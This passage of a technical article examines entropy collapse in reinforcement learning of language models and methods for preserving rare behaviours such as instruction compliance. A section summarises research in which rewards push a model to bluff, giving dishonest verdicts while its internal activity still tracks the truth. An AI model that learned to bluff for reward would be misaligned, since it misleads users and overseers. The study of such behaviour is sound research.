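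Uniform groups can explain the slow recovery but not the fall before it. At the initial success rate of 18.7%, only about 19% of groups would be uniform by the formula, and a uniform group contributes no update that could lower the success rate. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, further reduce the model's ability, but they did not test this. The gap was much smaller in a final evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, where the one-epoch model solved 59.7% of problems within ten attempts and the 5.8-epoch model solved 55.3%.

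A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 35% to 41%, far above the threshold, and all four of its versions improved slightly. This fits the explanation, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

Two attempts to rescue the overtrained Qwen model failed. In a single run, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 lowered its peak from 52.7% to 46.1%. The other attempt used label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token in the vocabulary some probability. This version solved 60.0% of problems on a single attempt before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it never solved more than 21.4% within ten attempts. A shortage of mixed groups can't be the reason, because at a 60% success rate about 98% of groups of eight would be mixed. The result is a reason to doubt that randomness alone restores a model's ability to learn. To help a model learn a constraint,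 the added randomness would have to produce compliant answers.

### Seeding the missing behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the shortage by supplying examples of the rare behaviour. When the training example is compliant, the compliant logit rises by η(1 − *p*) and the violating one falls by the same amount. The factor *p* drops out because the update includes the example whether or not the model would have sampled it. In the two-option model with η = 0.1, compliance goes from 0.1% to 50% in about 40 steps and from 10% to 50% in about 15. Learning rates differ between the two kinds of training, so these step counts are not directly comparable with those for reinforcement learning, but their ratio is. Reaching 50% takes 2.6 times as many steps from 0.1% as from 10%, compared with 76 times as many under the plain softmax gradient.

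Experiments by Razin and colleagues support this. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower rewards. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. When the fine-tuning used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the final reward was still 96% of what full fine-tuning gave. A little fine-tuning seems to be enough because it only has to make the behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to find.

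Reflection used this approach to teach Beam to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Beam rarely did so at first, and Reflection reasoned that reinforcement learning could not strengthen a missing behaviour. It therefore fine-tuned Beam on a set of examples, about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers. To generate them, Reflection took an earlier version of Beam that had already been trained to abstain and sampled it 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. It took the abstentions from questions that produced only wrong answers and abstentions, with abstentions in the majority. It took the correct answers from questions that produced only correct answers and abstentions, with correct answers in the majority.

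For reinforcement learning, the developer then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and kept only the questions whose responses differed in reward. It sorted these into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. Questions in the low-reward bands also needed at least one abstention among their responses. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model was right more than half the time. During training, confident errors became less frequent, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. Before this training, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Reflection doesn't report a run without the seeding or the selection, so we can't tell how much either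 contributed.

Selecting prompts helps most when compliance varies between prompts. Suppose the model avoids bullet points in 20% of its answers to 5% of the prompts, and always uses them on the rest. With eight answers sampled per prompt, a random batch of 64 prompts would contain about three groups with both compliant and non-compliant answers. A batch of 64 prompts from that 5% would contain about 53. If compliance is 0.1% on every prompt, selection doesn't help. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt would find a compliant answer for 1.6% of the prompts, but those prompts would be no more likely than the others to produce another.

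No equally complete example exists for an unrewarded constraint, but studies have tested parts of the process. Kwon and colleagues' rewritten examples raised capitals-only reasoning from zero to 35% of the relevant responses. If that rate held on every prompt, about 97% of groups of eight would contain both compliant and non-compliant responses, enough for a compliance reward to raise the rate further. They didn't go on to add such a reward. Yakovleva and colleagues did reward compliance, with a large effect, but they started from a model that still complied 13% of the time. The language rewards that kept Llama answering in Ukrainian applied from the start, when Ukrainian was still common, so they are evidence that rewards can prevent the loss of a behaviour, not that they can reverse it.

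### Recoveries without seeding

Some behaviours recover from very low rates without new examples. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that encourage a model to bluff. In the main task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is given facts and logical rules and must say whether a statement follows from them. Claiming that it does earns 0.6, even without a proof. When the statement doesn't follow, the honest answer earns more, but only if the model also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. The paper's formula for the expected push from a group contains the familiar factor *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability of the honest verdict, multiplied by the difference in expected reward.

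In one set of runs, an accepted list received a reward of 0.737. The untrained model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so honesty received 0.57 on average, compared with 0.60 for bluffing. Honesty fell in all four runs, in one of them from nearly 100% to 6% at step 80. But the lists the model still attempted improved, and once more than 81% of them were valid, honesty had the higher average reward and became more frequent again. In the run that had fallen to 6%, honesty reached 81% by step 120 and ended at 68%. In the other three, it ended between 78% and 85%.

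A control condition confirmed the cause. In these runs, an honest verdict earned a reward of 0.737 with 77% probability, whether or not the list was valid. The expected reward at the start was the same as in the other runs, but improving the lists did not increase it. All four control runs ended with at most 1% honest verdicts.

Honesty recovered only if the model's lists improved enough before its attempts became too rare, and this did not always happen. When an accepted list earned a reward of only 0.621, honesty had reached zero by step 60 in all three runs and stayed there until they ended at step 100. The lists would have had to be valid about 97% of the time for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty, and by then the model hardly attempted any.

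In another experiment, honesty fell for a different reason. Programming models had to say whether a function was correct or had a bug, and a claim of a bug needed an input that exposed it. One model initially identified 66% of the faulty functions. That share fell to 0% by step 30, was still only 1% at step 60, and then rose to 39% by step 100. On the faulty functions alone, the reward had favoured honesty from the beginning. But the training set also included correct functions, and learning to answer "correct" for those spilled over to the faulty ones. Once the model's answers on the correct functions had settled, this effect faded. When the researchers trained on faulty functions only, honesty rose from the start, but the model soon called every correct function faulty too.

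A model could still give honest verdicts in training when its measured honesty was 0%, because Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty at a temperature of zero, while the training rollouts were random samples. A model that gives the honest verdict with a probability of 20% on every prompt would score zero on such a test, yet 83% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain both honest and dishonest verdicts. Even the programming model's runs that never recovered produced a few honest attempts when sampled afterwards.

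The logic model also still knew which statements followed from the rules after it stopped reporting this honestly. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to detect whether a statement followed from the rules. In ten runs where honesty had collapsed, the classifier still ranked statements that followed above those that didn't in 92% to 99% of pairs. Some recoveries may have taken just a few dozen steps because the model only had to start reporting the distinction again, without relearning it.

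The researchers recommend rewarding the honest verdict generously at first and reducing the reward later. They tested this on a harder version of the logic task. In three runs trained at the low reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. Three other runs started from a model first trained with rewards for valid proofs and lists only. At the same low reward, their honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. For a constraint, this suggests rewarding compliance early, while it is still common, and reducing the reward only once compliant answers succeed as often as non-compliant ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on instructions about layout or language.

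### When a slowdown becomes a stop

In principle, freezing only slows the reversal of a habit. Compliance never becomes impossible under a softmax policy, so rewarding it will eventually raise the compliance rate, *p*. But the delay grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*. With 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts each, a compliance rate of 0.1% on every prompt yields 35 mixed groups in about 70 steps, while a rate of 0.001% takes about 6,800. If a real model needed about 35 groups, as in the puzzle world, an ordinary training run could reverse the habit at 0.1% compliance, but most runs would end too soon to reverse it at 0.001%.

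Sampling limits can turn the slowdown into a complete stop. If top-p sampling excludes a rare first token from every rollout, further training on that prompt never reinforces the token directly. The rate could then change only through shared weights, new examples or a different sampling setting. The third premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it holds in practice when almost no mixed groups are expected in the rest of the run.

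## Methods that keep entropy up, and their effect on constraints

Keeping a model's rollouts varied seems a sensible precaution if a habit is hard to reverse once they stop varying. Researchers have developed many methods for this, mostly to improve scores in mathematics and programming. Nearly all work on individual tokens, so they may or may not preserve variation in whether a response obeys an instruction.

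### Updates that raise and lower entropy

Hao and colleagues estimated how much each token's update changes the entropy at its position. The direction of the change depends on whether the rollout was correct and whether the token was common or rare. A token with probability π counts as common if ln π + *H* is positive, where *H* is the entropy at that position. At an entropy of 0.693 nats, for example, tokens with a probability above 0.5 are common.

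| Token | In a correct rollout | In a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it outweigh the updates that raise it, and most remedies are meant to shift this balance. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one method for estimating these changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the measured changes, compared with 0.06 for the covariance formula of Cui and colleagues.

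### A higher clipping limit

Clip-Higher, part of the 2025 DAPO recipe, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens in correct rollouts can gain probability faster. If this limit were the only restraint, a token with a probability of 0.1% would take 26 batches to reach 10% under the old limit and 19 under the new one. This could speed the spread of rare ways of breaking a constraint as well as rare ways of complying with it.

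The effect on accuracy is mixed. *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library, reports results from Cui and colleagues on seven mathematics tests. Clip-Higher raised the average score from 38.6% to 38.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model improved from 21.8% to 35.6% on the 2024 AIME but dropped from 84.2% to 77.2% on MATH-500.

Entropy can also rise too far. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and erratic after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. Lowering the upper clipping limit did not remove the plateau. A limit of 1.26 gave the best score on the 2024 AIME, 40.6%, compared with 32.3% for the standard 1.2.

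Early in training, the words the model chose where it was most uncertain included "wait" and "perhaps", but by steps 80 to 200 it mostly used stock openings such as "so" and "let" in those places. Token entropy can therefore be high even when the model's habits have narrowed.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to act on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For each token in a batch, both methods subtract the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences. Clip-Cov excludes from the update a small share of the tokens with high products. KL-Cov keeps them but applies a KL penalty to them.

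A high product can come from a common token in a correct rollout or a rare token in a wrong one, but common tokens can't reach very high values when entropy is low. For freshly sampled text, the average log-probability is minus the policy entropy, so at 0.37 nats even a certain token is only 0.37 above average. Multiplying that by 2.65, the largest possible advantage in a group of eight, gives about 0.98. The top 0.02% of tokens in Cui and colleagues' run averaged 5.65, so unless policy entropy was above about 2 nats, these must have been mainly rare tokens in wrong rollouts.

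This suggests that Clip-Cov can protect a rare layout from suppression. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a line with a dash, and does so in a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.77. The product is about 5.0, so Clip-Cov might drop that token from the update, which would then not directly lower the probability of the dash. This applies whether the instruction forbids bullet points or requires them.

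KL-Cov's average score was 2.0 percentage points higher than GRPO's at 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points higher at 32 billion, according to verl. For Clip-Cov, the reported averages imply gains of 1.8 and 4.5 points. The plain mean of the seven listed scores gives the same gains for KL-Cov, but 2.7 and 5.5 points for Clip-Cov. Once entropy levelled off in the GRPO run, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

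Jin and colleagues did not find a similar gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With four updates per batch, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.0% for both GRPO and Clip-Cov, and 43.5% for KL-Cov. They also tried dropping the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 44.9%, but entropy ended at 0.058 nats instead of 0.209.

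### Weighting successes and failures differently

Jin and colleagues' own method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. They tried three ways of setting it:

- The stage-based version keeps λ at 0 for the first half of training and then raises it steadily to 1.
- The epoch-wise version raises λ from 0 in the first pass through the data to 1 in the last.
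- The entropy-guided version starts at 0 and changes λ by 0.05 after each step, upwards if entropy is at or above a target of 0.2 nats and downwards if it is below.

The entropy-guided version ended with an entropy of 0.187 nats, close to its target. Its average accuracy of 45.7% was the highest of the three, but only 0.7 points above GRPO in a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ended at 0.195 nats and scored 21.6%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO.

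GRPO compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, the group's mean reward. To stabilize entropy, Wu and colleagues propose Quantile Advantage Estimation, which instead uses the *K*-quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline. For binary rewards, this baseline is always 0 or 1. With *K* = 0.4, it is 0 if at most 60% of the group's rollouts are correct and 1 otherwise.

For example, if three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1/0.484 ≈ +2.07 and the wrong ones have an advantage of zero. If six are correct, those six have an advantage of zero and the two wrong ones each have −1/0.433 ≈ −2.31. The model learns from rare successes on hard problems and from the remaining failures on easy ones. With a tuned *K*, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero, and Wu and colleagues report lasting gains in single-attempt accuracy.

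In the toy policy with one logit per answer, neither method changes which layout wins. Suppose that a share *s* of rollouts is correct and that correct and wrong answers have advantages of *A*₊ and *A*₋. With large groups and one update per batch, the average logit changes are

$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,\pi_c\,(1-s)(A_+ - A_-) \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad \Delta z_c = -\eta\,\pi_c\,s\,(A_+ - A_-) \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

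Setting *A*₊ to zero or moving the baseline changes only the shared factor *A*₊ − *A*₋, and therefore only the speed of training. In the earlier example, the compliant share of correct answers would still grow from 60% to about 83% by the time only 1% of answers were wrong.

Wu and colleagues prove that their baseline limits entropy changes in both directions, but the proof omits the term that makes the baseline cancel out here, so it doesn't apply exactly to this case. Yet Jin and colleagues' real runs ended at very different entropies depending on which sign of advantage they trained on. The toy policy must therefore leave out something important, probably rollout reuse and weight sharing, so it can't reliably predict how either method affects a constraint.

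### Balancing the updates

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, wanted a method that works with a single update per batch, where Clip-Higher has no effect because the probability ratio is still 1. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero with either eight updates per batch or one, mostly in the first 50 steps. Jin and colleagues found a much smaller drop with one update. The difference may be due to the higher learning rate that Xu and colleagues used for single updates (2.83 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶).

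The method, OPEFO, first estimates each token's effect on entropy. It then adds up all the increases as *U* and the sizes of all the decreases as *D*, and calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

The final step multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. The two groups then have the same estimated total effect on entropy, 2*UD*/(*U* + *D*), in opposite directions, so they should cancel.

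OPEFO can reverse the advantage of the more common of two equally correct layouts. Take the earlier one-step example with three possible answers, but let the two correct ones differ in layout instead of method. Treating each answer as a single token, the formula in the paper gives *D* = 0.190 and *U* = 0.042, so λ = 0.64. The ordinary and the balanced update change the probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Before | Ordinary update | Balanced update |
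|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points, correct | 60.00% | 61.07% | 60.11% |
| Bullet points, correct | 20.00% | 19.95% | 20.25% |
| Wrong | 20.00% | 18.98% | 19.63% |

With the balanced update, entropy falls by 0.0013 nats instead of 0.0121, and the rarer correct layout gains more than the common one. Learning is slower, with the success rate rising by 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. The update also makes bullet points more likely, which increases violations if the prompt bans them and compliance if it asks for them.

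Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO gave the best accuracy and the most stable entropy of the methods they tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Hao and colleagues propose a similar method, STEER, which reduces the weight of tokens whose estimated effect on entropy is unusually large. They report that STEER outperformed existing methods in mathematics and programming, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

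They also found that giving high-entropy tokens a larger advantage can speed up a fall in entropy that has already begun, because these tokens cause larger entropy changes in both directions. Jin and colleagues' results agree with this. Their run with such a method ended at an entropy of 0.017 nats, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

### Following a schedule

High entropy may be more useful early in training than at the end, when a developer wants reliable answers. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore vary the clipping limits during the run, and also make them depend on each token's probability. Loosening the upper limit for rare tokens raises entropy, and loosening the lower limit for them reduces it.

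The first of the three schedules tested raises entropy and then lowers it. The second lets entropy fall, then raises it and lowers it again. The third lets entropy oscillate between a floor at 20% of its initial value and a ceiling that drops steadily from the initial value to the floor. When entropy reaches the floor, the method switches to the limits that raise it, and when entropy exceeds the ceiling, the method switches to the limits that lower it. For a model that starts at 0.366 nats, the floor would be 0.073, and the ceiling would be 0.22 halfway through training.

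Chen and colleagues report that the schedules prevented collapse and improved scores on several benchmarks. But all three schedules aim for low entropy at the end. If the final decline in entropy favors the more common layout, the model could still settle into a habit of following or breaking an unrewarded constraint, only later in training. A developer who wants to reward compliance would do better to start before the last phase.

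### Entropy bonuses and explosions

In the experiments described earlier, an entropy bonus with a fixed weight worked only for a narrow range of weights. One solution is to adjust the weight automatically, as Jin and colleagues did in the run that kept entropy near its initial value. While entropy is below a target, the bonus is active and its weight grows by a fixed amount at each step. Otherwise the bonus is off and the weight shrinks. Entropy ended at 0.197 nats with a target of 0.2, and at 0.309 with a target of 0.366.

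A tiny entropy bonus can make entropy climb out of control, even though becoming completely random would lower the objective. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, token entropy can't exceed ln 150,000 ≈ 11.9 nats, so a bonus with a weight of 0.002 adds at most 0.024 to the objective, while a correct answer earns 1. One likely reason for the climb is that when every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so only the bonus changes the model. As this happens in more groups, nothing opposes the bonus in a growing share of the updates.

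Verma tried several methods in turn on a search agent based on Qwen3-4B. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, the rollouts became more alike, and learning stalled. The next two versions added entropy bonuses, and entropy either collapsed again or exploded. The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which only delayed the collapse.

The fifth version combined Clip-Higher with Clip-Cov, which acted on 0.02% of the tokens, and used no entropy bonus. Entropy fluctuated at first, stayed near 0.73 nats for a while, then declined slowly towards 0.64 by step 750. Verma reports that accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two question sets between steps 500 and 750. Each set has about 36 questions, so these gains amount to roughly three questions and two, far too few to show an improvement. The entropy record is more informative, although it comes from one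 agent and a single run per version.

### Accuracy compared in one setup

Jin and colleagues tested many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data and four updates per batch. The table gives the final entropy and scores for mathematics and programming. The reward covered only mathematics.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once in 64 attempts | Programming, average accuracy |
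|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |

Average accuracy in mathematics differed by little more than two points across these methods. All five methods for raising entropy increased the share of problems the model solved at least once, so some of the extra variety was useful. Mathematics training also raised programming accuracy from 3.6% in every case, but the final accuracy was at least a third lower with each of the five methods than without them.

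### What an outcome reward leaves undecided

None of these results show how a method that preserves entropy would affect an unrewarded constraint in the long run. For the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, we can work this out by finding the policy that maximises each objective. The results below are derived for a single prompt, not measured.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any policy that gives no probability to wrong answers has the maximum expected reward, however it divides the probability among correct ones. Suppose the model is told not to use bullet points, and that 100 correct strings avoid them and 10,000 use them. A policy that always writes the same bullet-free solution is optimal, and so is one that chooses at random among the bulleted solutions. A policy can therefore earn the maximum reward with any compliance rate from 0 to 100%.

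The reward therefore doesn't determine which rate a model will end up with. Without another term in the objective, the rate depends on the starting probabilities, the update rule and chance. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus leaves only one optimal policy, and so only one optimal rate.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o) - \beta\sum_o \pi(o)\ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}$$

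where π_ref is the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so *r*(*o*) − β ln(π(*o*)/π_ref(*o*)) must be the same for every answer. This gives

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

When two answers have the same reward, their exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If 90% of the reference model's correct answers avoid bullet points, 90% of the correct answers at the optimum do too. For a reward-neutral constraint, the overall compliance rate also stays the same, because the total probabilities of compliant and violating answers are multiplied by the same factor.

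The penalty therefore preserves the original rate, whether it is good or bad. If the reference model uses bullet points in 95% of its correct answers, the optimal policy will too. If fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made compliance rare, a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model helps keep it rare.

The optimum doesn't describe every step on the way there. In the worked example on the odd numbers, the odds of compliance among correct answers rose from 1.50 to 4.79 by the time 1% of answers were wrong. Adding the penalty's gradient at that point gives these rates of change:

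| KL weight | Change in log-odds of compliance, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0065 |
| 0.001 | +0.0061 |
| 0.01 | +0.0029 |
| 0.04 | −0.0079 |

The penalty weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would already be pulling the model back towards its original odds. A weight of 0.001 would barely slow the drift, much as the weaker penalty in *Echo Chamber* let one answer format take over. The weight doesn't affect the odds at the optimum, but it strongly affects how far a model can drift before the penalty pulls it back.

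### The optimum under an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus has no reference model. If α is the weight on the entropy of the whole response, the objective is

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o) - \alpha\sum_o \pi(o)\ln \pi(o)$$

and the same argument gives

$$\pi^*(o) \propto e^{r(o)/\alpha}$$

Every correct string now has the same probability, however likely it was before training. If 100 correct strings comply with the ban on bullet points and 10,000 violate it, the compliance rate among correct answers is 100/10,100, or about 1%. A model that complied 90% of the time before training would almost stop complying, even though the reward never favoured bullet points.

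An entropy bonus tends to lower compliance with constraints because they rule strings out. Suppose a model is told not to use commas, and a solution has ten places where a comma is optional. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions has no commas, so if all versions are equally likely, the compliance rate is 0.1%. Each further optional comma halves it. A ban on bullet points similarly rules out every solution with a list in any of many places. The bonus could instead raise compliance with an instruction that asks for more text, such as at least 500 words, because there are far more long strings than short ones.

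Using both terms gives a compromise, in which the ratio of the probabilities of two equally rewarded strings is their ratio in the reference model raised to the power β/(α + β). In the example with a reference compliance rate of 90%, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to each of the 100 compliant correct strings, and likewise to each of the 10,000 violating ones. Each compliant string is then 900 times as likely as each violating one. If α and β are equal, this ratio drops to √900 = 30. The total odds of compliance become 30 × 100/10,000 = 0.3, a rate of 23%.

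| Objective in addition to the outcome reward | Compliance among correct answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | Any rate from 0 to 100% |
| KL penalty | 90% |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus with equal weights | 23% |
| Entropy bonus | 1% |

### Why training stops short of the optimum

Real training runs end long before they reach either optimum. With a KL weight of 0.04, a correct answer's probability relative to a wrong one would grow by a factor of *e*²⁵, or about 70 billion, at the optimum. The optimal policy would therefore almost never make a mistake, while trained models still fail many problems. Reaching an optimum over all possible strings would also require the model to adjust each string's probability separately, which shared weights don't allow.

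Training with an entropy bonus stays even further from its optimum because a run samples so few of the possible strings. A thousand steps, each with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, produce 512,000 rollouts, while a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁷ strings of 100 tokens. The bonus doesn't directly raise the probability of a rare solution that violates the constraint until the model samples something close to it, so the model's original behavior can persist for a long time.

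Training code also usually averages entropy over tokens instead of summing it over the response. The two have the same optimum only if all responses are equally long. Averaging gives long responses no extra credit for their length, so the argument about minimum word counts may not apply. The 1% figure therefore indicates whether a pure entropy bonus raises or lowers compliance with a constraint, but doesn't predict the compliance rate after an ordinary run.

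### Instruction following in models with higher entropy

Jin and colleagues' results on IF-Eval partly test whether these methods keep compliance varied. The instructions in IF-Eval were not in the training problems, so any change must have spread from mathematics to other prompts. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. The table shows average compliance and the share of test items on which the model never complied in 64 attempts.

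| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy (nats) | Average compliance | Never complied in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 22.7% | 19.5% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 28.2% | 28.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 31.4% | 33.8% |
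| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| Reweighting, stage-based | 0.330 | 33.1% | 39.1% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 33.7% | 37.9% |

For this model, the runs with higher token entropy mostly failed completely on more items, whereas they should have failed completely on fewer if higher entropy preserved variation in compliance. The run with the lowest entropy had the fewest complete failures after training. The two runs with the most complete failures had entropy well above 0.3 nats, and they also had the highest average compliance. Training thus seems to have made some items reliably easier while making the model fail completely on others, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and keeping entropy up did not prevent this.

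The Llama results don't clearly support either side. The share of items on which the model never complied rose from 3.8% before training to 5.2% after GRPO. It was also 5.2% with entropy-guided reweighting, although entropy was five times as high. The rank correlation between entropy and the number of items a model got right at least once was +0.46 across the trained Llama models and −0.32 for Qwen.

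These comparisons have several weaknesses. Each method had one training run, and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best score on a mathematics test, but the entropy figures come from the end of training. The share of complete failures also does not measure how compliance varied on the other items. The results still show that a method can raise token entropy substantially without preserving the model's ability to obey each instruction at least occasionally.

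### When preserved variation helps

Even if a method does keep compliance varied, this only gives selection something to work on. In Reflection's equation for a habit and its alternatives, the compliance rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\kappa\eta\,g\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

The squared term is 0.0625 at a compliance rate of 50% and 0.0023 at 5%, so for the same selective advantage *g*, the next change in compliance is about 28 times as large at 50% as at 5%. With κη = 0.1 and a rate of 50%, compliance rises by 0.5 percentage points per step if *g* = +0.4 and falls by the same amount if *g* = −0.4.

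If breaking the constraint increases reward, preserving variation can speed up the loss of compliance. This fits the language experiments, where more varied sampling led Llama to produce the English answers that then replaced its Ukrainian ones. If compliance doesn't affect reward, variation doesn't make training favor either compliance or violation, so a developer who wants more compliance still has to reward it.

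A developer could test this by training the same model with and without entropy control, and with and without a reward for compliance, running each of the four combinations several times. If entropy control helps only by preserving variation, it should make the compliance reward work faster but have little effect on compliance when that reward is absent. Any consistent change in compliance without the reward would suggest selection by the task reward or a bias in the entropy method, such as an entropy bonus that favours violating answers because there are more of them.
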